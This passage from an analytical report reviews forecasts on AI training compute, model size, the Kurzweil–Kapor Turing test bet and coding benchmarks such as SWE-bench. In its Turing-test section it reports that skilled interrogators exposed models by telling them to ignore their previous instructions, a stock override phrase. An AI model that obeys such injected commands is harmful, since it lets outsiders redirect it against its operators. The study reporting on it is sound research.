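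The forecast on a related question was too low. For *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model*, Metaculus records a result of 50,900 chips for 2023. The forecast displayed with it had a median of 27,900 and a 75th percentile of 33,550. Only seven people had answered, so this is very weak evidence about Metaculus forecasters as a whole.

### The 10²⁶ question

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's total. No known model had used that much compute. Four months later Metaculus opened the question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which specified at least 10²⁶ FLOP and a date before 2026. By January 2025 its 31 forecasters put the probability at 90%, with an interquartile range of 82% to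 99%.

Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI that day, as Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* recounts. The revocation is very probably the reason for the annulment, although the matching date is the main evidence. The question needed a finding by the government, and the order was what required companies to give the government their figures, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* confirms.

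Metaculus could defensibly have left the question open instead of annulling it, because a federal agency could still have declared in 2025 that a model had crossed the threshold. If none did, the question would have resolved no. But that would have penalized forecasters for misjudging an election and its consequences, when most of them had presumably been thinking about chips.

The forecasters were right about training compute. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the annulment. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the question had asked only whether anyone would train a model this large, and had accepted Epoch AI's estimates, it would have resolved yes ten months before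 its deadline. The forecasters got no credit because the question's wording also involved the government.

### One hundred trillion parameters

The oldest of the large parameter-count questions resolved yes, which makes its result less informative. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) set a threshold that people often compare to the number of synapses in a human brain. When the question opened on 22 February 2020, the largest well-known language model, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion parameters, so the threshold was almost 6,000 times higher. Metaculus resolved the question on 28 March 2022, with 203 forecasters and a closing forecast of 90%.

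The model responsible apparently came from BaGuaLu, a Chinese project on a new Sunway supercomputer with over 37 million processor cores. No other known system came near the threshold. Ma, He and Qiu (2022) presented the project in *BAGUALU* at a computing conference on 5 April, eight days after the resolution. They report that their software trained models of 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second and "has the capability to train" models of 174 trillion.

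Press accounts disagreed about whether the developers had trained a model of this size or only had the capability to train one. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reported a trained model with 174 trillion parameters. The Decoder described the giant models as planned, with technical hurdles still ahead. The yes resolution is doubtful on a strict reading of "trained", because a team can show that its software handles a model of this size by running a few training steps, long before the model has learned anything useful.

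BaGuaLu could reach such a size because it is sparse. A sparse model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and processes each token with only a few of them. Engineers can add experts without adding much computation per token, as long as the machine has enough memory. At two bytes each, 174 trillion parameters fill about 350 terabytes, which a supercomputer can hold. The question had therefore become largely a test of memory capacity. In the month it resolved, DeepMind's Chinchilla set a new record on the MMLU exam questions with 70 billion parameters, about 1/2,500 as many as BaGuaLu's largest configuration.

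In a later, narrower question from 2023, Metaculus users forecast whether a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters would be trained before 2026. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, so the question excluded sparse designs. The 35 forecasters put the probability at 28% during 2025 and had lowered it to 15% by 1 November, two months before the deadline.

Even 15% looks too high given the compute such a model would need. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio it found made good use of a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, a dense model with 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2×10¹⁵ = 1.2×10³⁰ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2025 had used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth as much. With that compute, a developer could have trained a dense model of this size on less than one token per hundred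 parameters. Nobody had a reason to build such a model, except perhaps to set a record, and no developer is known to have announced one by the deadline. The question should therefore have resolved no, but it is unclear whether Metaculus has entered that answer.

### Open forecasts to 2030

One row of the maximum-compute question still has no result, presumably the row for the end of 2030, when the group is due to resolve. In October 2024, the median forecast for that row was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days (6.2×10²⁷ FLOP), with an interquartile range of 7.02 million to 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days (6×10²⁶ to 9.5×10²⁸ FLOP). Forecasting closed in March 2025.

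The Metaculus median for the largest training run by the end of 2030 already looks too low. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which is close to the forecast's 25th percentile with more than five years left. The record would have to grow only about 1.6 times a year from there to reach the median by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, or about 5×10²⁹ FLOP. That is 80 times the Metaculus median.

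Growth may well slow before then, because training runs on that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need gigawatts of power. Epoch AI has found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs grew only that fast after Grok 4, they would still reach roughly 8×10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030, near the top of the forecast range.

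A newer group of questions asks for the highest *estimated* compute by various years. In July 2025 its headline forecast was 5.9×10²⁶ FLOP, but the headline didn't show which year this was for. The forecast would be close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 if it was for the end of 2025, but far too low if it was for 2030. By June 2026 the group had 98 forecasters, a large number for this subject.

Some of the smaller questions have forecasts that are hard to reconcile with other estimates. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP) between* (2025) the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries had a median of 3.1×10²⁵ in July 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) expected a Chinese developer to follow after about 12 months. If the frontier grows fourfold a year and China is a year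 behind, the gap is three-quarters of the largest run's compute. A gap of 3.1×10²⁵ would then imply that the largest run in 2030 uses less compute than Gemini Ultra did in 2023. The forecast makes sense only if China almost catches up. More likely, the 23 forecasters stayed within the question's range, which ended at 5×10²⁶.

Metaculus has a question on how many FLOP the largest training run will use before the first year in which gross world product (GWP), the output of the world economy, grows by more than 30%. In June 2026, the median forecast was 5.5×10³⁰ FLOP, with an interquartile range of 4.1×10²⁸ to 1.1×10³⁹. Eight people had answered.

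The forecast for model size has been steadier. Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020) before 2030 have has been open since June 2020:

| Date | Forecasters | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 50 | 2.1×10¹⁵ | 3.7×10¹⁴ to 1.6×10¹⁶ |
| November 2025 | 51 | 1.0×10¹⁵ | 1.9×10¹⁴ to 7.0×10¹⁵ |
| June 2026 | 53 | 1.3×10¹⁵ | not shown |

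A model with 10¹⁵ parameters is plausible if it is sparse. With 5×10²⁹ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could train about 65 trillion active parameters, or one in 15 of the total, and some sparse models released in 2025 were already sparser than that. With the 6.2×10²⁷ FLOP that the maximum-compute forecasters expected, only about one in 140 could be active. The two groups of forecasters seem to have had different expectations. But if BaGuaLu's 1.74×10¹⁴ parameters count here, as they apparently did in 2022, the record was already close to the 25th percentile of the November 2025 forecast before most of these forecasters answered.

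### Resolution without disclosure

Most of these questions will resolve to an estimate, and its error can be as large as a year or two of growth in training compute. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, an error of a factor of three equals about nine months of growth, a factor of ten equals a year and a half, and a factor of 31 equals more than two years. A forecaster may correctly predict the compute used in a training run and still score badly because Epoch AI, with little information, estimated it a factor of three too low.

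The problem is worst near a threshold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks about a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The criteria give priority to statements by the developer, then to Epoch AI, then to experts, so forecasters at least know whose estimate will be used. But when the question opened, Grok 4's estimated training compute was 5×10²⁶ FLOP, half the threshold. Even an estimate with Epoch AI's highest confidence grade would not have ruled out that xAI had already crossed it.

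## The Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test bet and coding milestones

The best-known bet about AI depends on someone running a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass it by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would.

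### The terms of the bet

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, will give the money to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies and emotions, and that much of this knowledge never gets written down. He thought a computer that had learned from books would lack this knowledge, and that a smart judge could detect that. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and scientists to work out how the brain operates well within thirty years. He thought a machine that had mastered basic language could then read all human literature. Today's language models did learn by reading, as Kurzweil expected, but without anyone first reverse-engineering the brain.

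The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published, set out this procedure:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, join a committee and choose a third member. If they cannot agree, the foundation chooses.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know. None of the six may use AI to enhance their intelligence.
3. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four candidates (the computer and the three people), which makes 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent their life stories.
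4. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

The computer must meet the conditions in both steps 4 and 5, but it does not have to seem the most human. Suppose the three judges rank it 2, 3 and 1, for a median of 2. One person gets a 4 from every judge. The other two people get 3, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, so their medians are also 2. The computer ties with both of them and meets the ranking condition.

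A full session has at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. If each judge independently had a 60% chance of accepting the computer as human, the computer would convince two or more judges in about 65% of trials. Over three trials, it would have a 96% chance of doing this at least once but only a 27% chance of doing it all three times. The number the committee chooses could therefore largely decide the bet.

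Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a session before the final one in 2029, and whoever calls it supplies the computer. Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes in any session; otherwise Kapor wins.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus users have forecast the bet's outcome since 3 May 2020 through Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). In both October and November 2025, Metaculus showed a community prediction of 85% from 525 forecasters.

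Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less confident. Its main market on the bet stood at 58% in April 2025. At another point that year, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed the same market at 52% and a second one at 55%. In July, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was at 60%.

Part of the gap may come from how markets work. A trader who believed the true probability was 85% and bought at 60% in July 2025 could expect a return of about 8% a year until the end of 2029. Many traders would prefer a bet that paid sooner, so the price can stay below the probability they believe is right.

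But another Metaculus forecast is closer to Manifold's odds than to 85%. In October 2025, the median forecast from 175 users on *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, which implies a slightly above 50% probability that an AI will pass before 2030. Two months earlier, the interquartile range ran from August 2026 to September 2033. This test may be stricter than Kapor and Kurzweil's, and different people answered, but a gap of about 30 percentage points is large for two tests this similar and is a reason to doubt the 85%.

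### Three things to estimate

Kurzweil's chance of winning is roughly the product of three probabilities: that an AI could pass, that someone would then supply one that imitates a human well enough, and that the test would then take place or Kapor would concede. The product is about 86% if each probability is 95%, but about 55% if each is 82%. Modest doubts about each step are therefore enough to explain the difference between Metaculus and Manifold.

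Traders commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* disagreed about the second and third steps. One argued that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. Another thought the bet would most likely end with one side conceding without any test.

The rules do not provide for a concession and make Kapor the winner unless a computer passes before the end of 2029. If Kapor conceded and the foundation announced that Kurzweil had won, the Manifold market at 60% could resolve yes, because it depends on that announcement. Metaculus administrators would have to decide whether an AI had "completed" the test even though it had not been held.

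In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, made headlines for supposedly passing a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

### Experiments with short conversations

The best evidence about whether an AI could pass comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). In the study, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as interrogators. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. An AI that nobody can tell from a person should be chosen as the human half the time.

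The researchers told some models to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They told others little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 new online participants.

| System | Persona instructions | Chosen as human, 5 minutes | Chosen as human, 15 minutes |
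|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot) | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they were not just guessing. The persona results also weaken the argument that nobody will build a good enough imitator. A page of instructions changed the outcome, and anyone can download Llama's weights and train the model further, whatever its developer wants.

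These conversations were much shorter than the bet's two-hour interviews, and the five-minute games had a median of eight messages. Among online participants, Llama's share fell from 65% to 56% with the longer limit, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Llama's drop is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with more time helping the judge. Llama's overall five-minute score was also 56% because it includes the undergraduates, who were harder to fool.

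*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) provides more weak evidence for an effect of length. Its 251 participants compared real online group discussions with simulated ones, and the preliminary finding was that longer discussions were easier to tell apart. They only read the discussions and could not question anyone.

The judges would also differ from those in the experiment, where interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried commands such as telling the AI to ignore its previous instructions, though they may have been more skilled in general. Kapor sits on the committee that picks the judges and can push for people who know such methods. Jones and Bergen suggest future tests with experts, and tests lasting an hour or more.

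Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, which counts against Kapor's original argument that they would expose a machine that learned from books. The researchers think these questions were weak because the models' training text is full of descriptions of love, weather and the like. The tests lasted only five minutes, though, and such questions might still expose a machine over two hours.

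### Fixing real software

Coding benchmarks are much cheaper to run than the bet's test. In SWE-bench, an AI receives the code of a real Python project and a report of a problem and must change the code so that a set of tests passes.

The 25 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) gave a median of 30.9% for the best score before 2025, with an interquartile range of 29.4% to 34.8%. The result was 29.4%. The question stayed open until 31 December 2024, so these figures are probably from when it closed, in which case their accuracy shows little foresight.

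That same month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a different version of the benchmark from the one in the forecast. OpenAI released this version, a set of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers, in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The 40-point gap between o3's score and the 30.9% forecast therefore doesn't measure the forecasters' error.

Most later forecasts were about SWE-bench Verified:

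| Quantity | Forecasters | Median (interquartile range) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score by end of 2025, AI Digest survey | 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score by end of 2025, Metaculus | 10 | 94.2% (90.5–96.9) | 80.9% |
| Date of 75%, Metaculus | 9 | 29 July 2025 (February 2025 to September 2026) | during 2025 |
| Date of 90%, Metaculus | 13 | 21 September 2025 (March 2025 to July 2026) | not by end of 2025 |

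Ten people forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) between 9 and 17 February 2025, through a Harvard student group. Their forecast was 13 points too high, almost twice the survey's error, and even their 25th percentile was nearly ten points above the outcome.

Epoch AI found three common arguments among the survey respondents who explained their answers: coding suited the new reasoning models, labs worked hard to raise this score, and benchmark scores tend to approach their maximum quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thought all three were broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and the models it had run had together solved 87% of all tasks. To reach the Metaculus forecast of 94.2%, a single model therefore had to solve nearly every task that was not faulty,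 including some that no model had solved in Epoch AI's runs.

The forecast on Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) was much better. Its median was slightly early or slightly late, depending on which scores count. In May 2025 Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 with one attempt per task, and 80.2% when the model made several attempts and software picked the best. With single attempts, Anthropic's models passed 75% at the end of September, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%. Both dates are about two months from the median and well inside the interquartile range.

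Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) expected the next 15 points to take less than two months, but the record rose only about nine points between o3's announcement and the end of 2025. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja later gave an 85% chance that a model would pass 90% by the end of August 2026, a month after the upper end of the Metaculus interquartile range.

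### Competition problems

Metaculus has a much older question with more forecasters, *When will an AI be able to solve over 80%* (2021) of competition-level coding problems on its first try. In March 2025, its 139 forecasters had a median of 2027, with an interquartile range of 2025 to 2029. The question was still open in October 2025, and the median had moved to 26 May 2027.

The question's title sets the threshold and limits the AI to one try, but it does not specify the problem set. The problems probably come from APPS, a benchmark Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released a month before the question opened. "Competition" is the hardest of its three levels, and under its strict measure a program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

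That would explain why the question stayed open while AI did well in live contests. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming competition. The best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini solved ten, or 83%. But 12 contest problems are not a benchmark, and OpenAI's models needed nine submissions for the hardest problem and could run code to check their answers.

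In July 2025, the 25th percentile of the Metaculus forecast was 21 July 2025, and in October it was 27 September 2025. The forecast therefore put about a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed or were about to. Some forecasters may have thought that AI could already meet the milestone but that nobody had published the score.

Few people seem to be checking how models score on APPS competition problems. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, apparently lists a best first-try score of 38%. That is hard to reconcile with the ICPC results unless the strongest models are missing from the list.

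Metaculus also has forecasts for the easiest APPS problems, but only six or seven people made them. For one year, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy* was 11.9% and the result was 7.08%. For another, the median was 42.5% and the result was 54.5%. Both results fell within the interquartile range, but the second was at the very top of it.

Questions about winning a contest outright have clearer outcomes. Beck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024) had a closing forecast of 0.8% from 489 forecasters, and it resolved no.

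### When a benchmark falls out of use

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that tasks and answers had appeared in models' training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that three leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, because contamination can make rivals look better.

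OpenAI also criticized the tests themselves. According to the blog Useful Machines, it audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, far more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had assumed. If the tests for most of these problems reject correct code, a model would struggle to score much above 84% without remembering the original fixes, and the 80.9% score at the end of 2025 is less puzzling.

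The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to a harder successor, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Forecasters on the open Metaculus questions now have to estimate both whether an AI could achieve a qualifying score and whether anyone will publish one. A score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified could resolve the date question without showing much about coding ability, unless the criteria exclude contaminated models. If no qualifying score appears, the SWE-bench question can stay open until the end of 2061, and the question on competition problems until 2081.
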